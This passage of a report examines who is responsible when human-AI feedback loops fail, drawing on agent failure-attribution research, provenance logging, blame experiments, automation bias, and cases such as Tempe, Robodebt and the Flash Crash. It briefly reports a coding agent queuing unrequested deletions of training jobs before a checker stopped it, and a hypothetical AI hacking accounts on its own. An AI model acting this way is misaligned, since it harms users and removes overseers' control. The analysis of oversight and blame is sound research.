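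"Inevitable" is also a strict standard, because a run that is going badly may still recover by luck. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) instead estimates the chance of success by restarting the agent many times from different points in a failed run. In 47 failed coding runs with a median length of 75 steps, the decisive step came, at the median, 28% of the way through. The chance of success fell suddenly in some failures ("cliffs") and gradually in others ("erosion"). Naming a single decisive step in an eroded run is mostly a convention, and the year of drift in the benefits office looks more like erosion than a cliff.

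### How well AI models find the step

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, uses the correction definition. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, and experts labelled the agent and step at fault in each. Of these runs, 58 come from a hand-designed team and average 29 steps. The other 126 come from teams assembled by software and average 9 steps.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested twelve models on part of this benchmark. Their October results include these:

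| Model | Right agent, long transcripts | Right step, long transcripts | Right agent, short transcripts | Right step, short transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68% | 36% | 65% | 52% |
| Qwen 7B, a small open model | 46% | 0% | 30% | 13% |

The percentages come from only 28 long and 63 short transcripts. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 10 of the long ones, one fewer than the older Opus 4.8. It named the right agent in 23, but in 13 of those it picked the wrong step. Naming the agent may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which one to repair, but an inquiry also needs the right step, because the caseworker's hurried confirmation in January and her sincere mistake in December call for different judgements.

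Zheng and colleagues did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. More elaborate methods have so far helped only a little with long transcripts. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step, and its method found the right step in 33% of these transcripts. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that rerunning the failed task many times found the right step in 41% of long transcripts but only 24% of short ones. Attribution is much easier when a single agent did all the work. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves such transcripts out of its tests because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum.

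Small models seem to encode more about the failing step than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify failing steps from the internal activity of seven open models. Qwen 7B named the right step in 14% of the short transcripts with the best of three prompting methods, while a probe found it in 48%. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The name may be too strong, because the probe was trained on labelled transcripts and the prompted model was not. But when they strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer, the model's own score rose to 30%.

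Some of the models' apparent errors are cases where the label itself is disputable. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. In one run, the agent in charge told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made a mistake, so a label that names only one of them is arbitrary.

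### Rerunning the failure

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators should not infer causes from a finished transcript, because a reader cannot distinguish a step that caused the failure from one that merely accompanied it. They want investigators to return to a saved state in the middle of the run, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the agent continue.

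Similarly, software by Ma and colleagues proposes a faulty step, edits the plan or instruction there and reruns the task from that point. This fixed 18% of the failures in one set of tasks and 28% in another. Several edits could each fix the same run, so a successful repair shows that a step was a cause of the failure but not that it was the only cause.

A rerun is informative only if the saved state is complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved like one another, but when tools failed 20% of the time, the copies behaved differently from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have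 revealed the problem.

In a loop of humans and AI agents, an investigator could restore the agent to its state in March but not the caseworker, so the investigator would still have to assume how she would act in any rerun.

### Why loops are harder

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the 2025 benchmark, replays a successful run up to some point and then introduces an error. It contains 12,326 failures made this way. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps a run only if the error changed the outcome from success to failure, so the error is known to be a cause. However, *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer. A loop that has been running for months also rarely contains just one error.

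Suppose a caseworker asks an agent to find a claimant's missing payslip. The agent searches the wrong folder and finds nothing. The caseworker repeats the request three times, the agent searches the same folder each time, and she records that the claimant withheld the payslip. A better search in any round would have prevented the mistake, as would a better request after the first failure.

Researchers have different rules for this kind of case. Liao and colleagues pick the first occurrence of a repeated error, which here is the agent's first search. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excuses a first attempt as legitimate exploration and counts only the repeats. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fault the party giving instructions if it keeps repeating them despite signs of failure, and the party carrying them out if the instructions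 improve but the results do not. Their rule points to the caseworker. We cannot choose between these rules using the transcript, because each depends on a view of what people and agents should do when a first attempt fails.

An error may also pass through a party that had no duty to catch it. The letter agent repeated a false total, but Liao and colleagues would treat it as a carrier of the error rather than its source. The vendor's monthly updates likewise carry caseworkers' mistakes into the scores. Investigators can trace those mistakes through the records, but they can call the vendor only a carrier if it had no duty to check the examples it received.

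The human part of the loop often has the least detailed record. The log may include every instruction the agent received, while the caseworker's entry reads only "confirmed, 10:42". She may have confirmed because she found the file convincing, ran out of time or misread it. The office could ask her to write down her reasons, but she might write them to justify a decision she had already made. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly warns that AI agents' notes on their own progress are self-reports, and recommends taking evidence from the place where an action has its effect. A telephone bill listing a call to the employer would be better evidence that the caseworker checked than her own note saying so.

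### What a provenance record must hold

A provenance record links each action to the inputs, instructions and approvals behind it, but many logs contain only what each agent produced. Chen and colleagues collected records of 220 failures that include the inputs. An AI system that could look through the full records identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. They also estimate that developers cannot reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset from output-only logs.

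Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five things that a record must support:

| Requirement | Auditor's question | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Which records the agent requested and what it received |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier attempts, blocked actions and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Whether a caseworker confirmed the claim before the letter went out |
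| Responsibility attribution | Who was behind it? | The chain from the person who made a request to the tool that carried it out |
| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the record? | A digital seal that reveals later changes |

An audit can fail because the log lacks a single field. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can use it to determine whether a letter was approved, no matter how many other events it records.

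Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, would also record what each party knew or could reasonably have foreseen at the time. For the vendor, this would include when it learned that a tribunal had overturned accusations. They judge foreseeability by what a reasonably informed party in the same role would have expected, so that nobody benefits from keeping poor documentation. Such a record would help an inquiry apply the knowledge condition for blame. Hu and colleagues then convert the evidence into shares of responsibility that sum to one and assign any remainder to institutions. This assumes a fixed total, which blame does not seem to have.

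Keeping such records need not add much delay. Nian and colleagues describe a system that checks each tool call before it runs and seals a record of it, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A harder problem is that an action can happen without being logged. Jarmak describes software that changes something in another system and then crashes before recording the change. If the letter agent crashed this way, the log would show no letter, and a replacement agent might send a second one. The agent should therefore record what it is about to do, under an identifier that any retry reuses. An auditor would then at least know that a letter may have gone out.

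### Who acted and who asked

The system that Nian and colleagues describe is more reliable at recording which agent acted than at recording the chain of requests behind the action. Suppose the office lets its agents obtain bank statements only when a caseworker has asked for them, and an auditor finds this entry: "14:06, records agent, requested twelve months of bank statements, delivered." The entry is accurate, but at least three different sequences of events could have led to it.

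| What happened before 14:06 | Did the office follow its rule? | Where an inquiry should look next |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker asked for the statements | Yes | Her reasons for asking |
| She asked for one missing payslip, and a planning agent turned this into a request for statements | No | Whoever configured the planning agent |
| Nobody asked, and the records agent requested them unprompted | No | Whoever gave the records agent access |

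If the entry also identified the task that led to the request, the auditor could rule out that nobody asked for the bank statements. To tell whether the caseworker or the planning agent chose them, the auditor would need the wording of the caseworker's instruction to the planning agent and of the planning agent's instruction to the records agent. Without this information, suspicion is likely to fall on the records agent and the people who run it, because the log names no one else.

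Suppose the office kept all of this, and the records show that the planning agent widened the caseworker's request and that a notice about the bank statements appeared on her screen for four seconds before the request went out. We would know who did what and when, but not whether she had a duty to read the notice, whether the vendor had a duty to stop its agent from widening requests, or whether the agency had a duty to block requests that no caseworker had made. Any of them could have prevented the disclosure, and each may have been relying on the others. Hu and colleagues accept that technical systems cannot make these judgements by themselves, and want people to document each party's obligations before deployment.

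A log can include an agent's instructions. In the payslip case, it would show that the checking agent was told to compare the total with the payslips and did not. But an AI agent cannot bear duties, so investigators would still have to find out who was supposed to make sure that the check worked. It might have been the vendor that supplied the checking agent, or the agency that sent out letters based on that agent's approval. If anyone had written that duty down, it would be in a contract, a job description or a statute.

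## Who is blamed and who had control in organisations

Most people who blame somebody for an accident do so after hearing a short account of who did what, without ever seeing the logs or contracts. Managers, journalists and jurors do the same, often before an inquiry has worked out who could have prevented the harm.

### Experiments on blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments built on one story, in which bank accounts are hacked and their owners lose money. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. In the first experiment, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to hack the accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user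 45.

Later experiments varied how much the instruction specified and swapped the roles, so that in some versions an AI instructs a human.

| Instruction | Who instructed whom | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | Human instructed AI | 87 | 47 |
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | AI instructed human | 57 | 87 |
| Make money | Human instructed AI | 50 | 74 |
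| Make money | AI instructed human | 26 | 94 |

In the bottom two rows, blame follows control fairly well, since whoever chose to hack the accounts gets most of it. In the top two, the human's blame is 87 whether they gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less able than a human to depart from its instructions. That assumption is reasonable about the human in the story, who could have refused, but less so about a caseworker whose employer expects her to follow the scores. People who judge her the same way will overestimate how free she is to depart from the scores.

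The participants also gave AI systems a good deal of blame, though most philosophers think AI systems cannot bear blame. The participants may disagree, or they may have used the scale only to indicate that the AI was where things went wrong.

Participants blamed the human less when the story included more parties. In one version, a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out. Blame for a user who had asked only for money then fell from 50 to 28, though the user had done exactly the same thing. Each party had its own scale, so participants could have blamed everyone fully. This result fits Levy's complaint that people treat responsibility as a fixed total, but not perfectly, because adding a developer who had skipped the security tests lowered ratings of the user and hardly changed ratings of the AI. A vendor might therefore change how much people blame a caseworker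 by describing its product as five cooperating agents instead of one, even if she acts no differently.

All five experiments used the same crime, with participants from Britain and the United States, and the story always made clear what each party had done. Influence also ran only one way, from the instruction to the act.

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied a setting a little closer to a feedback loop in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*. Their 50 participants watched 16 simulated commutes in which a woman called Jane and an AI driver shared a car and arrived late. Jane knew which roads were closed, and the AI knew where traffic was heavy. Partway through, the AI asked Jane who should drive the rest of the way, and her answer was final.

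The commutes came in pairs that looked the same, but in one of each pair the opposite answer would have got Jane to work on time. Participants held her about 6.5 points more responsible in those cases, although the uncertainty around this figure just includes zero. They also held her more responsible when her answer was a bad bet given what she knew. On average they held her more responsible than the AI, whose rating depended mainly on how long it had driven.

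So participants tended to judge the human by what else she could have chosen and the machine by how much it did. By this standard, a caseworker who has the final say on every claim will always look responsible, because she could always have chosen otherwise. But individual participants varied a lot. The researchers' full model of Jane's responsibility predicted the average ratings best, yet it best described only 3 of the 50 participants. For 21 of them, the best predictor was how long she had driven. Control also switched at most once, and Tsirtsis and colleagues leave more frequent switches to later work.

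### Correcting the wrong decision

People inside a loop need to know what went wrong because they are about to do the task again. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play six rounds of a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's. The player's choice changed the battle, which changed the next recommendations, so each round was a small loop of one person and two AI advisers. A round lasted up to seven minutes, and the final score appeared at the end.

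Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet players who kept the same approach to defence often switched from attacking early to attacking late after a bad game, while they mostly kept their timing after a good one. Players who lost heavily also became more cautious in general, including some who would have done better by taking more risks.

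Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decision and the wrong adviser. The evidence is stronger for the wrong decision than for the wrong adviser, because Parakh and Feigh inferred what players thought from how they played. They asked the players about each adviser but did not analyse the answers. A player who delays the attack, for example, may just want to keep aircraft in reserve for defence. The "best" strategy is also only the one that did best in these games.

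Still, the players had a score after every game and no one to protect, whereas the benefits office has no such score and does have people to protect. If a tribunal overturns thirty accusations, the manager may send the caseworkers on a course in reading payslips, because their names are on the decisions, and leave the vendor's examples unchanged. A wrong diagnosis like this does more damage in a loop than after a single accident, because the uncorrected part continues to affect later rounds.

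### Whether reviewers catch errors

A manager who blames the caseworker assumes that a person who reviews an AI system's output can be expected to notice its mistakes. A large body of evidence contradicts this assumption. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A person may then fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or may follow its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong.

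*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can get round the restriction by adding someone to rubber-stamp the decisions. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none defines it precisely.

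Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people cannot do what these policies ask. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training and explicit instructions to check a system do not remove automation bias. Explanations of a system's output sometimes make people trust it more, even when it is wrong.

Overriding the machine more often is not a solution either. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the score would have released, and they have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. An office that judged oversight by the number of overrides would have rated these judges highly. By contrast, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Competent review is therefore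 possible, but an agency has to show that its own reviewers can do it.

Much of this research concerned risk scores and similar predictions. AI agents instead request permission to act, and they may do so hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to run a command or take some other action. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the requests are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree when they have something they can readily judge.

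The company tested what users miss by having 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replacing one request partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making the checker the default. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Low stakes might explain why the refusal rate was low throughout, but not why it fell, unless the careless testers also had the most requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

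About 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. This creates a small feedback loop, since users who tire of approving requests later see fewer of them and have fewer chances to notice a bad one.

A user's approval still leaves a record that looks like a decision. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those that used the checker. An investigator reading the logs of the hand-approved sessions would find the user's approval next to the harmful action.

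In one long session inside the company, the agent queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors, and the checker stopped it. An engineer who had already approved sixty requests that afternoon might well have approved the deletions too. Her approval would have been little evidence of what she knew, like the caseworker's signature on the fortieth file of the day.

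### Answering for someone else's decision

Some workers have to answer for an AI system's decisions without any power to change them. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The six doctors kept the final say, but the five bank workers did not. An automated system approved or refused each loan, and the workers told the customer. One said of customers who were refused, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

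The bank workers often had no answer. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations who applied for loans. Only one was successful, and all he could do was apologise. Two branch managers knew of customers who went bankrupt after a medical crisis or a natural disaster, but the system gave them little means of taking this into account. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability–authority asymmetry, which in this report's terms is accountability without control.

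The five workers in management could depart from the system's recommendation, but they had to justify doing so, while nobody asked them to justify following it. A recruiting director said his team usually went along with the AI unless someone had a very strong reason not to. In a loop, this kind of pressure can affect the agent's training as well as cause individual mistakes. If the benefits office demanded written reasons from caseworkers who cleared a flagged claim but not from those who confirmed the flag, caseworkers would confirm more flags, and the vendor would train the agent on those confirmations.

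The study is small, and each arrangement occurred in only one industry, so the complaints may be due as much to banking as to AI. Facing an angry customer is also different from being blamed for a harm. The researchers did not interview customers or the people who had bought the systems.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the system and the people who built and run it.

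One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the operators had to infer it from a tank that misled them. Repairs to a clogged pipe had set off the accident. Managers had known about trouble with that pipe for weeks and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

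Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but she objects to treating those actions as the full explanation. Without this limit, anyone who worked alongside a machine could use her term as an excuse. To show that someone was a moral crumple zone, we have to show both that they had little control and that others with more control escaped blame.

A wrongful arrest in Detroit meets the second part of the test better than the first. Police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed what he called a horrible investigation, not the technology, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green concludes that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers. He is probably right, but the detective could have compared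 the man with the photograph, and the chief's greater responsibility does not reduce the detective's.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish opens her article with a crash whose legal consequences were still unknown when she wrote. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

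According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact, leaving that to the operator. Uber had also switched off the car's original collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Vasquez, the operator, was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

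The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works, is closely related to automation bias. The board considered Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

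In 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, ABC15 reported, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

Vasquez only partly fits the description of a moral crumple zone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and watching the road was her main job. But Uber could foresee that some operator would eventually look away, just as the benefits manager could foresee that some caseworker would skip a forty-minute check. Vasquez was criminally punished for failing to act in the last few seconds, but no one was convicted for Uber's decisions in the preceding months to remove the second operator and disable the emergency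 brakes.

The board's task is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Quoting its finding of "probable cause" as a verdict on Vasquez therefore misuses the term.

The crash resulted from a one-way chain of causes. The car's smooth driving may have made Vasquez less attentive, but her inattention did not affect how the car drove until the moment she was supposed to intervene.

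### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, resembles the invented benefits office more closely than any other case here. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared it with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. This did little harm to people with steady wages, but someone who had worked for half the year and claimed honestly for the other half would seem to have hidden income. Officers had previously checked such discrepancies with employers. Under the scheme, the department made recipients disprove the debt themselves, sometimes years later.

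In July 2023, a royal commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people who did not owe it.

The commission's account is unusually clear about who knew what. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averaged income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal to cabinet nevertheless indicated that no new legislation was needed. Frontline staff objected to the results. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other recipients could not learn of them.

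Robodebt was also a simple chain, with a fixed averaging rule and no AI agent. Tribunal rulings should have formed a feedback loop that corrected the rule, but officials prevented this. The problem of many hands is a poor excuse here because, although many people took part, a few of them had both the warnings and the power to stop.

In this case, the official findings did blame people who had control. The commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name and, in a sealed chapter, referred some people for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024 Australia's public service commissioner found that twelve current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct. But the money came from recipients, who paid first, and then from taxpayers, who funded the refunds and a further A$112 million in compensation.

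### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. This was a true feedback loop, and three sets of investigators have attributed it differently.

US regulators published their account that September. An investment fund wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value depended on the S&P 500 share index. Someone there chose an algorithm that would sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The loop then worked like this:

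1. The algorithm sold contracts, many of them to high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second.
2. These firms did not want to hold the contracts, so they sold them on, often to one another.
3. All this reselling raised the trading volume.
4. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

Over 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Other buyers withdrew as the price fell. The exchange's computers then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

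The regulators put the fund's sale at the start of this sequence but did not accuse the fund of breaking any rule. The fund had other ways to sell. This sale took about twenty minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken the fund more than five hours.

Five years later, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, to make other traders believe that many people wanted to sell, an illegal practice called spoofing. The authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served and a year of home confinement.

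Academic studies give Sarao's role less weight. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the market's orders and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that he could not have foreseen it. They thought the fund's large sale in an already nervous market explained the data better. The most active high-frequency traders were part of the feedback loop, but a 2017 paper by Andrei Kirilenko and three fellow economists found that they traded during the crash much as they had on the previous three days.

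These accounts conflict less than they seem to. As with the two links in the benefits office, several changes could each have prevented the worst of the fall. The algorithm could have taken account of the price, or the high-frequency traders could have held what they bought. An inquiry will find the fund if it starts from the largest order, and Sarao if it looks for a crime. His guilty plea establishes that he deceived other traders, but not how much of the crash he caused. He could be fully to blame for spoofing even if he contributed very little to the crash.

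### Whether blame followed control

| Case | Loop or chain | Who could see the problem | Who could stop it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Chain | The operator, had she watched the road; Uber, which knew its system's limits | The operator in the last seconds; Uber in the months before | Herzberg, who died; the operator, through probation |
| Robodebt | Chain, with the corrections blocked | Government lawyers, frontline staff, tribunal members | Ministers and senior officials | Recipients, then taxpayers |
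| Flash Crash | Loop | Nobody saw all of it at the time | The fund, by pausing its algorithm; the exchange, by halting trading | Investors who sold at the bottom; Sarao, for spoofing |

Blame matched control most closely in the robodebt findings because the commission could compel officials to produce documents and testify. It used dated advice and emails to establish what each person knew before each decision. A criminal court in Arizona, by contrast, had one defendant and no reason to ask why Uber had removed the second operator.

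The Flash Crash is a harder case because the person who controls a loop may not know it. The fund could have broken the loop at any moment by pausing its algorithm, but as far as its traders could tell, the algorithm was doing what they had asked. Some investors who sold at the bottom did not bear their losses, because the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from their level just before the collapse. Someone who sold at a 65% loss got their shares back, but someone who sold at a 55% loss did not. The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the market had closed, when traders already knew which of their trades they would want cancelled.

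## Assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong

The exchanges chose which Flash Crash trades to cancel when everyone could already see who would gain. A legislature can avoid this by deciding who is responsible for a loop before anything goes wrong. It can also spare victims from having to trace causes. To do that, the cleaner would need the vendor's records and an agreed model of the office. Rules made in advance can assign liability or forward-looking responsibility without settling who is to blame.

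### Four rules and a loss of 100

Suppose the accusation cost the cleaner 100 in lost payments and legal fees. A court that examined everyone's conduct would put 60% of the fault on the agency, for the clearance target and the skipped phone call, and 40% on the vendor, for its choice of examples.

Under *strict liability*, the vendor pays 100 if the cleaner shows that a defect in the vendor's agent caused the loss. The cleaner does not have to show that any engineer was careless. In practice the rule may be less strict. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that since 1998, influential guidance for American judges has judged design defects by a test that is closer to negligence and weighs a product's risks against its usefulness. A court using that test would probably ask whether the vendor could have afforded a random sample of claims, which is close to asking whether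 it was careless.

Under *employer's liability*, also called vicarious liability, the agency pays because the caseworker was careless in the course of her work. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *Law of Risky Agents*, propose that people who use AI agents be liable for the resulting harms much as an employer is. Because AI agents have no intentions, courts would judge their behaviour by objective standards such as reasonable care. Under this proposal, the agency could not reduce what it owes claimants by replacing the caseworker with software.

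When several parties are liable, the law also determines how much the cleaner can collect from each. *Joint and several liability* lets the cleaner collect all 100 from either the agency or the vendor, and whichever pays can usually recover the other's share. Under *proportionate liability*, each owes only its own share.

| Rule | Who pays the cleaner | If the vendor is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability of the vendor | Vendor 100 | The cleaner bears 100 |
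| Employer's liability, with no deduction for the vendor's part | Agency 100 | Agency 100 |
| Joint and several liability | Either pays 100, then they settle at 60 and 40 | Agency 100 |
| Proportionate liability | Agency 60, vendor 40 | Agency 60, and the cleaner bears 40 |

Proportionate liability fits a loop badly because the court has to divide the loss before the cleaner can collect all of it. Using Shapley shares instead of fault, the court would charge the agency 68 if it divided the error in the caseworkers' findings, but only 50 if it divided the excess in the agent's scores. Under joint and several liability, the cleaner collects the full loss first, and the two organizations, which hold the records, then argue over how to split it. The drawback is that the agency may pay 100 for a loss that was 60% its fault, but otherwise the cleaner, who did nothing wrong, could be left to bear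 the other 40.

### Giving someone a reason to prevent the harm

Such rules can prevent harm as well as compensate for it. Suppose a random sample of claims would cost 70 for each false accusation it prevented. A vendor that had to pay the full 100 for each accusation would buy the sample. If the vendor expected to pay 40 and the agency 60, neither would save enough to justify buying it alone, even though together they would save 100. Joint and several liability has the same weakness once the two have settled with each other. They could share the cost of the sample, but only if both knew about the loop and could agree on terms.

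LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, recommends identifying the harm precisely and finding the actor best placed to prevent it. A loop may have several such actors, but the law need not put pressure on all of them. In the worked example, halving the strength of either link removed nearly three-quarters of the excess error, and halving both removed only a little more.

Choosing the wrong party can be worse than dividing the loss. If the sample cost 120 while relaxing the clearance target cost 30, a solely liable vendor would keep paying 100 for each false accusation and raise its prices to cover the payments. The manager would have no direct reason to change the target.

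There is also an argument from fairness. The agency saves money by having an AI agent sort claims. If it does not pay for the resulting errors, honest claimants are subsidising that saving.

### Paying without being at fault

These rules can take money from people who did nothing wrong. *Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, says this has troubled theorists who think tort law exists to do justice between the parties. The article responds that a defendant can wrong someone without being careless, by handing over work that one person owes another to a tool that cannot care how it turns out. Unlike a fraud score, a caseworker can notice that a claimant is frightened and slow down. The argument is strongest where nobody reviews the score. It is weaker in the benefits office, where a person makes each decision, though six minutes per file leaves little time for that kind of care.

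The philosopher Trystan Goetze proposes *moral entanglement* as a moral counterpart to strict liability. Goetze argues that people who create an autonomous system are connected closely enough to its actions that they should take responsibility for them, even when they are not at fault. Bernard Williams describes a similar case, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but we would think less of him if he felt only what a bystander feels. Likewise, a vendor's engineer who had taken every reasonable precaution might still owe the cleaner an explanation and some help putting things right.

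Entanglement is useful where there is a responsibility gap, because it gives the cleaner someone to turn to without pretending that anyone was at fault. Its limits are harder to set. In a mixed loop, the agent's makers include everyone whose decisions trained it, so the caseworkers are entangled too. It would be odd if a caseworker who never knew that the vendor used her findings owed as much as the engineer who decided to use them. Under a sensible version of the idea, people who chose to shape the agent would therefore owe more.

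A rule that victims be paid quickly can also hide who was at fault. Suppose the agency sends the cleaner 100 within a week. The money comes out of a budget, the manager keeps the target, and neither the cleaner nor the agency has much reason to pay for an investigation. The same thing could happen fifty times before anyone noticed that most of the payments went to people with irregular earnings. The cleaner should still be paid quickly, but the rule should also require an inquiry once similar payments pile up, and the records needed for it should be kept.

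### European rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly assigns forward-looking responsibility. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, from *deployers*, who use it in their work. In the benefits office, the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so the fraud-scoring agent would very probably count as high-risk.

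Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, build in logging and human oversight, and monitor the system after sale. Under Article 15's clause on feedback loops, the provider of a system that keeps learning after it goes on the market must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must deal with any loops that remain. This describes the vendor's monthly updates well, although the vendor might argue that an agent it retrains in its own offices and then reissues does not "continue to learn". The clause does not clearly cover the caseworker's changing judgement. A separate article requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone would probably not have protected her.

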